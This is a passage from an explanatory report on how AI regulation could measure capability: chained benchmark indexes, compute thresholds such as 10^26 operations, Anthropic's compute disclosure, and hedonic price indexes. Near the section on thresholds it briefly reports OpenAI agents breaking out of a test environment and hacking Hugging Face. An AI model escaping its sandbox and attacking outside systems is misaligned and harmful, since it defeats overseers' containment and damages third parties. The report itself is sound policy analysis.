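The formulas so far require both models to have taken the same tests, which often isn't possible for models a few years apart. At the turn of 2026, version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis index used ten tests, nine of which Aigazine named. By November, version 5.0.1 used none of those nine in its original form, though it included newer editions of two, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench. Tests leave the index because leading models all score near the top, as VentureBeat reported when version 4.0 dropped three of them in January.

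The new basket in version 4.0 lowered the highest score from 73 to 50, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A law that imposed duties at 60 points would have covered the leading models under the old version and none under the new one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 73 to 70, also fell behind it, 48 to 49.

Chaining is the usual way to compare things that have no basket in common. If models A and B both took the old tests, and B and C both took the new ones, we can compare A with C by multiplying the index from A to B by the index from B to C. Each link can use up-to-date tests and weights. But small inconsistencies between links can accumulate, a problem economists call chain drift.

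Suppose a developer's first model scores 10 in coding and 10 in biology. Its second scores 5 and 20, and its third returns to 10 and 10. The weights are (1, 1) for the first model, (2, 0.5) for the second, and (1, 1) again for the third. A chained Laspeyres index uses the earlier model's weights in each link:

- First to second: (1×5 + 1×20) / (1×10 + 1×10) = 25/20 = 1.25
- Second to third: (2×10 + 0.5×10) / (2×5 + 0.5×20) = 25/20 = 1.25
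- First to third: 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56

The third model is identical to the first, but the chained Laspeyres index makes it appear 56% more capable. If duties began at 1.5 times the capability of the first model, they would apply to an exact copy of it. The chained Paasche index ends at 0.64. The direction of the drift depends on how the weights respond to the scores. Here the weight on coding rose as the coding score fell. If the second model's weights had been (0.5, 2), giving the higher weight to the higher score, the chained Laspeyres index would have ended at 0.74.

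Fisher's formula gives 1 for both links in this example and shows no drift, but it can drift over longer sequences. Diewert and Shimizu give an example with two products, one of which is temporarily half price. Its sales jump from 10 units to 5,000, drop to 1 when the offer ends because shoppers have stocked up, and then return to 10. Prices and quantities finish where they began, yet the chained Laspeyres price index ends at 1.87, the Paasche at 0.51 and the Fisher at 0.98. The sales figures imitate Dutch supermarket data, in which a half-price offer on a detergent raised sales about a thousandfold. Diewert (2021) warns that chained indexes built from such data typically show trends "too large to be credible".

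AI scores probably fluctuate less than detergent sales, but retired tests create another difficulty. Suppose models A and B score 95 and 98 on an old test, and 5 and 20 on its harder replacement. B comes out 3% more capable than A if they are linked through the old test, but four times as capable if they are linked through the new one. The date of the switch can therefore affect the result more than any change in the models. Statistical linking is meant to address this by estimating the difficulty of tests and the ability of models together.

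Drift is also hard to detect. *Tests for price indices in a dynamic item universe* (2018) points out that the only way to check for it is to compare the chained index with a direct one. When too few tests are still in use for a direct comparison, nobody can tell how far the chained index has drifted.

### Comparing many systems at once

Multilateral methods compare many countries or dates together so that the results are consistent with each other. The best known is GEKS, named after Gini, Éltető, Köves and Szulc. The World Bank uses it in the International Comparison Program to calculate purchasing power parities, the exchange rates at which different currencies buy the same amount of goods.

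GEKS starts by calculating a Fisher index for every pair. To compare X with Y, it takes the direct index and the indirect indexes through each of the other countries or models, and averages them geometrically. With T models in the comparison:

G(X→Y) = [F(X→1)F(1→Y) × F(X→2)F(2→Y) × … × F(X→T)F(T→Y)]^(1/T)

Here F is a Fisher index, and the list of T models includes X and Y, so the direct comparison counts twice. The results are transitive, but the World Bank acknowledges that a change in the mix of economies changes the comparison between any two of them.

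With only X and Y in the group, GEKS gives the same answer as Fisher, and Y leads by 14%. When W, the coding specialist, is added, GEKS becomes the geometric mean of the direct index, 1.14, counted twice, and the index through W, 0.72, counted once. The result is 0.98, which puts Y 2% below X. Adding W reverses the order of X and Y even though neither has changed and Fisher's formula ranks W below both, so GEKS has the same flaw as win rates. Van Veelen notes that GEKS can also violate his third condition by ranking one country above another that consumes more of every good.

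Other multilateral methods have different flaws. The Geary–Khamis method values every country's goods at a single set of average prices. It satisfies van Veelen's third condition but breaks the fourth. The World Bank avoids methods of this kind because they give more weight to the prices of large, rich economies, which makes poor economies look richer than they are. The equivalent for AI would be to let customers of the most widely used model set most of the weights. *Transitivity, Substitution Bias and the Fixed Basket Multilateral Walsh Index* (Abe and Rao, 2022) proposes using a common basket to make the results transitive and monotonic. The basket is an average over all the countries, so adding a country can still change it.

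One partial solution is to freeze results after publishing them. The International Comparison Program has a rule called fixity, which keeps the relative volumes of two economies in the same region the same when regions are combined into a global comparison. Artificial Analysis does something similar for its AA-Briefcase test, which gives models Elo ratings based on head-to-head comparisons. It freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so later models can't change it, though the company reserves the right to change the scale. Freezing would protect a developer from being reclassified because of someone else's release, but the results would then depend partly on the order in which models were added.

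### What a rule has to fix in advance

A legislature using an index can avoid most of these problems by settling a few things before testing begins. It has to choose the basket, meaning the exact version of every test and the grading method. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that graded some of its tests and updated one of the tests, and scores rose slightly. A system just below a legal threshold could have crossed it that day without changing.

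The law or its annexes must state the weights as numbers, along with the purpose they serve. If the purpose is to find dangerous systems, weights based on market value will be wrong however carefully someone estimates them. The law also has to specify who may revise the weights and how often. Artificial Analysis can change its weights whenever it likes, and in September 2026 it doubled the share given to private test material, to 40%, to make gaming harder (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That was reasonable for an index meant for customers, but a developer can't plan around a legal threshold that changes without notice.

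The reference date has to apply to both the model and the weights. "More capable than X" could refer to X's score at release or its score today with better tools, and the weights could come from either date. For X and Y, the choice of weights alone decides whether the duty applies. A usable clause might cover any system whose weighted total on six named tests exceeds X's total on 1 January 2027, using the weights in force on that day. With constant weights, the comparison is transitive, and other companies' releases can't affect it.

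Finally, the law needs a linking method for when the basket needs replacing. Joseph Lowe, who described a fixed-basket price index in detail in 1823, suggested a new basket every five years, which is far too long for AI. The simplest method would be to run X on the new tests and reset the threshold at its new total, which avoids chaining. Some systems would still move across the threshold because the new tests measure somewhat different abilities, so the law should specify whether they gain or lose duties immediately. Because developers regularly withdraw old models, the regulator would also need a right to keep a working copy of X, together with the tools and settings used in the original test.

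## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Unlike an index of test scores, training compute does not require anyone to agree on tests, weights and dates or to run the tests. But it measures what went into a model, so it is a useful stand-in for capability only if models trained with more compute are generally more capable. That was roughly true when legislators chose their thresholds. In December 2026, however, a co-founder of Anthropic, a leading developer, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations in the California and New York laws.

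### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that compute was the best available measure for picking out models that deserve a regulator's attention. Their most important premise is that compute tracks risk, which depends on three links: more training compute goes with lower prediction loss (the model's average error in predicting unseen text), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk.

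The link between compute and loss is the best established. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, loss falls predictably as parameters, data and compute grow, following a power law. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, put the exponent for compute at about 0.05:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. The link between loss and capability is looser. Heim and Koessler note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on some of these, even larger models did better again. Risk is even harder to predict because it also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself. If the links from compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk each had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk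 would be only 0.8³, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

The evidence that directly connects compute to capability also reflects improvements in training methods. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compared models by the length of the tasks they could complete, measured by how long a person would need. Models with ten times the compute could handle tasks about five times as long. But the models with more compute were mostly newer and also had better training methods, and the comparison couldn't separate the two effects. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines them, modeling task length as dependent on compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. A legal threshold that counts only operations doesn't include that factor.

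Heim and Koessler's other reasons for using compute are practical. Compute is easy to calculate, and developers plan large training runs carefully, so they know the approximate total in advance. A regulator can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Outsiders can also check the figure, since a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's code or data.

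A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model. By contrast, a developer might be able to lower its score on a particular benchmark without giving up much real ability. The argument for compute is strong for large reductions but weak for small ones. If the scaling exponent is 0.05, cutting a run's compute by a tenth raises the loss by only about 0.5%, so a developer planning a run just above a threshold could get below it and still have a nearly equivalent model.

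Finally, training cost rises with compute, so a threshold spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and a run of 10^25 about $7 million, using what they called a rather optimistic price for renting chips. They expected this protection to weaken as chips improved, since operations per dollar had been doubling roughly every two years.

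They therefore recommend using compute only as a first filter. A cruder measure should trigger lighter duties, so crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment. A few precautions could apply from the start, as long as the developer can drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. Other regulators use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

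When California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he questioned whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation rather than on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that without some filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which large companies could afford but many startups couldn't. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release. The essay relied on the observation, accurate at the time, that the most capable language models had consistently been trained with the most compute.

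### How to count the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 operations. In training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. The usual estimate for pretraining is therefore:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

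Meta published both numbers for the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, which it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European threshold and less than two-fifths of the American one.

Someone who doesn't know N or D can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's rated speed and the fraction of that speed it achieves. For example, an Nvidia H100 is rated at about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16,000 of them would take about 69 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

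Both methods require choices that can substantially change the result. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, N should include only the parameters each token passes through, which may be a small fraction of the total.

Numerical precision also affects the operation count. Chips can usually perform 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The American laws count an operation the same way at either precision, so for the same chip time, a developer that trains in 16-bit arithmetic will record about half as many operations as one that trains in 8-bit, or fewer.

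Reinforcement learning fits the formula badly. The model first generates attempts at a task, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and then trains on them, which takes about 6. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the most useful 2 trillion. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10^24 operations and training takes 1.2 × 10^24, so the total is 3.2 × 10^24 if both count. Grading the attempts may require another model, which uses additional compute. The definition in California's SB 53 doesn't specify which of these steps to count.

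### Some operations matter more than others

Sara Hooker objected more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Heim and Koessler summarise the paper, she doubted that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete. An example in the forum post on task length supports her. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B used roughly as much compute as OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 but could complete much longer tasks.

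Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had overlooked the purpose of the thresholds. A filter only has to identify models worth a closer look, and they thought the European and American rules mostly used compute as one. They agreed that the link between compute and risk could weaken, particularly if pretraining became less important, but expected this to happen gradually. Their reply is convincing as long as few dangerous models fall below the threshold, since sensible duties above it do nothing about the models below.

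In 2025, writers from the research institute Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind pointed out that a compute threshold counts every operation as if each contributed equally to capability. This mattered little when legislators drafted the EU AI Act, because pretraining made up 90–99% of the total. Since then, developers have put much more compute into reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and related methods to teach a model to work through problems step by step.

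OpenAI's o1 shows how much difference this can make. The paper's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o by adding less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. At its highest setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering, which uses no training compute. According to the paper, spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely changed the scores. A regulator looking only at total training compute would have seen the two models as almost identical.

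R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a second example. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

Regulators could weight each kind of compute by its contribution to capability. But that would turn the count into an index, and someone would have to choose the weights and revise them as methods changed. Epoch AI notes that researchers understand little about what each kind contributes, and even less about how they interact. Reasoning training, for instance, works well only on a strong pretrained model.

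Some of the compute behind a model may not appear in its total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. According to Epoch AI, policies typically count only the student's own training run. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and distils it into a student with 4 × 10^25. The student falls below the American threshold of 10^26, although much of its ability comes from a run above it. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would close this gap, but every student of that teacher would then exceed the threshold, including a tiny one meant for a phone.

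Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, has a similar effect. Producing the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. The EU AI Act's recital counts this compute, but the Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. Models now also filter training data and build the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to decide where training a particular model begins.

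Even so, Epoch AI saw a use for compute thresholds, for much the same practical reasons as Heim and Koessler. It also predicted that frontier capabilities would probably continue to appear in the models that used the most compute.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on 4 December 2026, disclosed Anthropic's record of prediction loss since 2023. It responded to a proposal from OpenAI that companies use loss to pace development. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had become the main source of growth in capability, so total training compute now reflects capability much less well than loss does. He thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not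 limit the speed of its own research. His view carries some weight because his 2020 study helped persuade the industry that compute mattered so much.

The same day, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, posted on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 operations, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many had taken considerably less. backslashN reports that McCandlish then confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, so omitting that training doesn't explain why the models fall below the threshold. It is less clear whether the figure includes synthetic data or the compute of any teacher models.

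McCandlish didn't give a total for each model, and his "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks these probably include Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and perhaps Opus 5.5, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably fall below 10^26. He also speculates that Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos 5. If he is right, the most capable Claude models still exceed the threshold, at least one model below it owes some of its ability to a larger one, and Kaplan's prediction hasn't come true yet.

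Nesov's own estimates show how hard it is to judge compute from outside. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives about 3 × 10^26 operations by the standard formula. After the disclosure, he suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. Both guesses were consistent with what outsiders could see, yet they put the models on opposite sides of the threshold. Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can check compute depends on regulators having access to records from developers or cloud providers. Laboratories keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this much had a downside for Anthropic.

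The disclosure also affects proposals for international agreements to monitor large groups of chips. backslashN worries that if frontier models need so little compute, a country could train one on unmonitored chips. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods have cut the requirement by a factor of three. A model at the same level would still take 10^26 operations, and a stronger one would take more. A run of that size would occupy 30,000 H100 chips for over three months at 40% of their rated speed, which is large enough that inspectors would have some chance of finding it.

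### What the disclosure means for thresholds at 10^26

A first filter has to miss almost no models that deserve a closer look. According to Anthropic, the US threshold of 10^26 operations now misses several models that were at the frontier when they were released. Stricter duties for models above the threshold would not catch them.

The effect on Anthropic is limited for now. Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, so Anthropic remains covered if Mythos or Fable exceeded that threshold. But the law requires a published report only for each new frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for models below the threshold. A company that followed Kaplan's scenario, and stayed at the frontier without ever crossing 10^26, would not be covered by the law at all.

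McCandlish thought the gap had already mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that reliance on the compute threshold had left the incident outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That may be because the incident did too little harm, rather than because the model used too little compute, so the state's statement is weak evidence against the 10^26 figure.

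The European threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the American figure, would cover all the Claude models McCandlish described except any trained with less compute than that. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for the same threshold in rules for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient. That makes the disclosure somewhat more credible, though claiming to need less compute than everyone else also helps Anthropic promote itself.

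A lower threshold would not stay adequate for long. Suppose training a frontier model takes 8 × 10^25 operations today. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, but itself estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall. At the older rate, a developer could match today's model with less than 10^25 operations in just under two years. At the 16-fold rate, it would take nine months.

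In November 2026, California's government recommended going beyond frontier models and setting baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would avoid missing an efficient model, but Transformer's objection applies. Testing every model thoroughly is expensive, and testing only some requires a filter.

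### How many models exceed the thresholds

The number of models above 10^26 is uncertain because most developers don't publish their compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model it estimated to be above that level. Extrapolating from past trends, it projected 10 such models by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projections for the start of 2027 ranged from about 10 in a conservative scenario to about 80 in an aggressive one.

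These projections cover only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many citations, and only those with a new training run. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. A regulator that counted every released version separately would get a higher total. There is less information about the 10^25 threshold, where Bertuzzi's forecast of tens of models gives only a rough idea of the scale.

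The projections for 10^26 may also be too high. They assume that the compute in the largest training runs keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, and they start from outside estimates of the compute used for past models, which were apparently too high for Anthropic's. When New York's law takes effect in January 2027, there could therefore be fewer models above the threshold than Epoch AI expected, and many models below it could be more capable than Grok-3, the first to cross it.

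## Hedonic methods: measuring quality through prices

A model's price reflects what customers will pay for it, whereas training compute measures the resources used to build it. If customers pay twice as much for one model as for another, they presumably find it more useful. The hedonic method estimates how a product's price depends on its characteristics, which gives a price for each characteristic even though none is sold separately. An index of test scores needs such prices for its weights to reflect market value.

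Economists developed the method to correct price indexes for changes in product quality. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* gives the example of a $1,500 computer whose maker doubles its memory from 32 to 64 megabytes without changing the price. A regression had estimated the value of memory at about $1.69 a megabyte, so the extra memory was worth $53.95. The Bureau would therefore record a price fall of 3.6%, while an unadjusted index would show no change.

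### From cars to a general theory

Andrew Court of General Motors named the method in the 1930s and applied it to cars. The method remained marginal until 1961, when Zvi Griliches used it in a report for a committee reviewing the US government's price statistics. Moulton (2001), in *The Expanding Role of Hedonic Methods in the Official Statistics*, credits Griliches with showing that it could solve problems in measuring quality change that economists had thought intractable. By 2001, indexes that used hedonic methods covered 18% of final spending in US GDP.

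Sherwin Rosen supplied much of the theory in 1974. He described a competitive market in which every product is a bundle of characteristics, and showed how buyers' and sellers' choices together set the prices of different bundles. Triplett (1986), in *The Economic Interpretation of Hedonic Methods*, compares this to a shop that sells only ready-filled trolleys of groceries. A loaf of bread has no listed price, but a shopper can work one out by comparing enough trolleys. Triplett calls a price inferred this way an implicit price. If both sides of the market are competitive, the implicit price of a characteristic is proportional to the value of one more unit to the buyer and to the seller's cost of providing it.

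### Reading an index off a regression

The most common version is the time-dummy regression:

ln p = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + δ₂D₂ + δ₃D₃ + … + error

Here p is a model's price and the z's are its characteristics. D₂ equals 1 for prices from the second period and 0 otherwise, D₃ does the same for the third period, and so on. The β's measure how much the price rises with each characteristic. Each δ is the part of the change in log price since the first period that the characteristics don't explain, so the quality-adjusted price index for period t is exp(δₜ), with the first period at 1.

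Suppose three AI models are on sale in the first year. They score 40, 50 and 60 on a benchmark and cost $1, $2 and $4 per million tokens. In the second year the 60-point model still costs $4, the other two are no longer sold, and new models scoring 50, 60 and 70 cost $1, $2 and $4. In the regression, ten more points double the price. The average score has risen from 50 to 60, so at the old prices the typical model should cost twice as much, but the geometric mean of the prices has risen only from $2 to $2.38, or 19%. The index is therefore 1.19/2, or 0.59, and the price of constant quality has fallen by 41%.

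The traditional alternative, the matched-model method, compares only products on sale in both periods. In this example that is the old 60-point model, which still costs $4, so the index does not change. A plain average of the prices rises 18%, from $2.33 to $2.75.

A third approach, imputation, uses the regression to estimate what a product would have cost in a period when nobody sold it. At first-year prices, the three new models would have cost $2, $4 and $8. They sell for half that, while the old model sells for its full first-year price, and the geometric mean of the four ratios is again 0.59. The two hedonic methods agree here because ten points double the price in both years, but they can differ when the value of a characteristic changes. Gordon (1990), in *Computer Processors and Peripherals*, describes a common remedy, which is to run a separate regression for each pair of adjacent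 years and link the results. With small samples, however, the coefficients can fluctuate or even change sign.

None of these indexes measures how much better off customers are. Ariel Pakes showed in 2003 that a hedonic index gives only an upper bound on the change in the cost of living. This is roughly because a customer who can still afford the old level of quality is at least as well off as before, and may do better by choosing something else.

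### The computer price index

Until December 1985, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, had no acceptable price index for computers. It used an index equal to 1 in every year, as if computer prices had never changed. *Quality-Adjusted Price Indexes for Computer Processors and Selected Peripheral Equipment* (Cole, Chen and colleagues, 1986) describes the joint project with IBM that produced the replacement.

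The processor regression used list prices for 67 models from four manufacturers between 1972 and 1984. It related the log of price to the logs of speed and memory, with a dummy variable for each year. The coefficients were 0.80 for speed and 0.17 for memory, so doubling the speed raised the price by 74% (2^0.80 = 1.74) and doubling the memory raised it by 12.5%. A processor with twice the speed and memory of an old one should therefore have cost 96% more. If it sold for the same price, the quality-adjusted price had fallen by 49%.

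Measuring speed was harder than measuring memory. Earlier studies had timed a single instruction, such as an addition. Cole and colleagues instead used a weighted average over the instructions in a typical mix of jobs, and warned that the measure was only as good as the choice of jobs. They also found that the market was often out of balance, with old and new technology of the same speed and memory selling at different prices for a while. Adding the memory chip's generation to the regression noticeably improved the fit.

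According to Moulton, the Bureau's computer index fell by an average of 17.5% a year from 1959 to 2000. Gordon's index for processors fell from 133,666 in 1951 to 100 in 1984, or about 20% a year.

Hedonic adjustment doesn't always make much difference. In the US consumer price index, it lowered the annual rate of price change by about 6.5 percentage points for computers, but by only 0.1 for televisions. Moulton also cites Federal Reserve research in which matched-model indexes for computers and semiconductors captured all of the quality change when weighted by current sales. Matched-model indexes can work when sellers cut the prices of old products as better ones appear, but they fail when old products keep their list prices and stop selling.

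### The price of AI at constant quality

AI developers rarely change the prices of existing models, as the forum post *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes for proprietary models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much a matched-model index misses as a result. Zhu combined results from 64 benchmarks into one capability score per model, then ran time-dummy regressions on list prices per token in rolling 13-month windows. From January 2025 to July 2026, matched-model prices fell by 7% a year, while the hedonic index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the hedonic index's whole decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. Half of that decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't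 fall from January to July 2026.

Most other studies measure only how fast the lowest price of reaching a fixed score is falling. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks and found that the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. The researchers regressed the log of this cost on the model's score and the date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They then tried to isolate technical progress by looking only at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their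 prices close to cost. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attributed about a 3-fold fall each year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a wide 90% interval for this figure, from 1.5 to 6.8.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. They estimated the cheapest way to reach each level across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu also reports an OECD index, based on model characteristics, that fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025.

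| Study | What it prices | Period | Times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model with a fixed score | About three years | 9 to 900 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed level | Since 2023 | About 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| OECD, reported by Zhu | Models of constant quality | March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4 |
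| Zhu | Tokens at constant capability, all listed models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

### Why the rates differ so much

How fast costs fall depends heavily on the level of performance held constant. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. At those rates, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost about $320 in a year in the highest band and $5,900 in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that techniques such as distillation may have helped the stronger models more. Prices probably also fall faster in the highest band because a newly reached score has only one or two sellers, who can charge a lot until competitors arrive.

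The results also depend on which models are included. Studies of the cheapest models track the most competitive part of the market, while Zhu's index covers every model on sale. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, their rates fell by nearly half.

Prices per token can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. A reasoning model may be cheap per token but expensive per answer, and another model may be expensive per token but cheap per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* reports that scoring about 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold, which implies that the price per token nearly tripled. Zhu tried to build a price index per completed task but couldn't establish whether it had risen or fallen, because the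 token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026.

Even for one set of prices, the estimated annual fall depends on how the capability scale is built. Zhu's estimates range from 29% to 59%. The low end comes from dropping six benchmarks that showed signs of having leaked into training data. Dropping them barely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them enough to reduce the estimated fall from 59% to 32% when Zhu treated the scores as exact. Two good benchmark collections can therefore rank models almost identically but give very different measures of the gaps between them.

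### What a price leaves out

A hedonic regression could in principle define "more capable than X" as "worth more than X at a given date's prices", but the market's valuation of capability changes over time. Zhu found that, with all his benchmarks included and the scores treated as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable sold for about 3.5 times as much in the earliest 13-month window and only 1.9 times as much in the latest. Without the six suspect benchmarks, the premium instead rose from 1.3 to 1.6 times. The capability required to meet a threshold set at twice the value of a reference model would therefore have changed, but the direction is uncertain because it depends on whether those six benchmarks are included.

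Zhu's regression also has only one characteristic, overall capability, so it gives no separate weights for coding and biology. Adding separate scores would only partly solve this, because models that are good at coding tend to be good at biology too, which makes the two weights harder to estimate. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of each estimated weight is about 2.8 times what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

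This correlation can also produce meaningless weights. Triplett describes a study of refrigerators in which the number of ice-cube trays was one of the best predictors of price. The trays' implicit price was far higher than their price in a shop, because refrigerators with more trays were better in other ways. Skill at growing viruses could get a high coefficient in the same way, because expensive models have more of every skill. If the regression isolated the effect of this skill, the coefficient would probably be close to zero, since few customers need it. A regulator could not use either coefficient to judge how dangerous the skill is.

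Safeguards raise a similar problem. Triplett points out that legally required smog controls add to the price of a car without improving it as transport. A filter that blocks questions about weapons likewise costs money to run and is worth little to most customers. If the developer passes on the cost, the safer model costs more, and a naive regression would count the price difference as quality.

Prices also depend on the seller. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open-source models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet open-source models supplied less than 30% of the tokens, and the blog post *Tokens Aren't Fungible* concludes that buyers care about much more than intelligence. An open model at a tenth of the price is not a tenth as dangerous, and it may be harder to control. The Toulouse School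 of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* argues that developers' pricing suggests they are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. If legal duties depended on price, developers would have another reason to charge less.

Finally, an unreleased model has no price, so regulators can't use market prices for the models they most need to assess before release. They could estimate a price from a model's test scores, but they would have to extrapolate beyond every model on the market, and the regression would have no coefficient for a new ability that nobody has sold.

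Quality-adjusted prices are more useful for predicting how quickly a dangerous ability will spread. Once a regulator has identified a worrying score on a relevant test, the falling cost of reaching that score shows roughly when many more people will be able to afford the ability. The regulator would need to track the price of that specific score, because the rates at which prices fall vary so much.

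### Weights based on harm

The natural replacements for market prices are the risk weights described earlier. A simple version multiplies three estimates:

weight = attempted attacks per year × increase in the chance of success per point × damage from a successful attack

For example, if there are 10 attempts a year, an extra biology point raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, and a success would cause $30 billion of damage, the weight is $30 million a year. Trials that compare people working with and without a model can help estimate the increase in the chance of success. The other two numbers depend more on expert judgment, particularly for attacks that have never happened.

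Suppose the same experts estimate that each coding point adds $10 million a year to expected harm, while customers would pay $2 for an extra coding point and $1 for an extra biology point. Model Y scores 40 points higher than X in coding and 20 points lower in biology, so it is worth $60 more to a customer, but its expected harm is $200 million a year lower.

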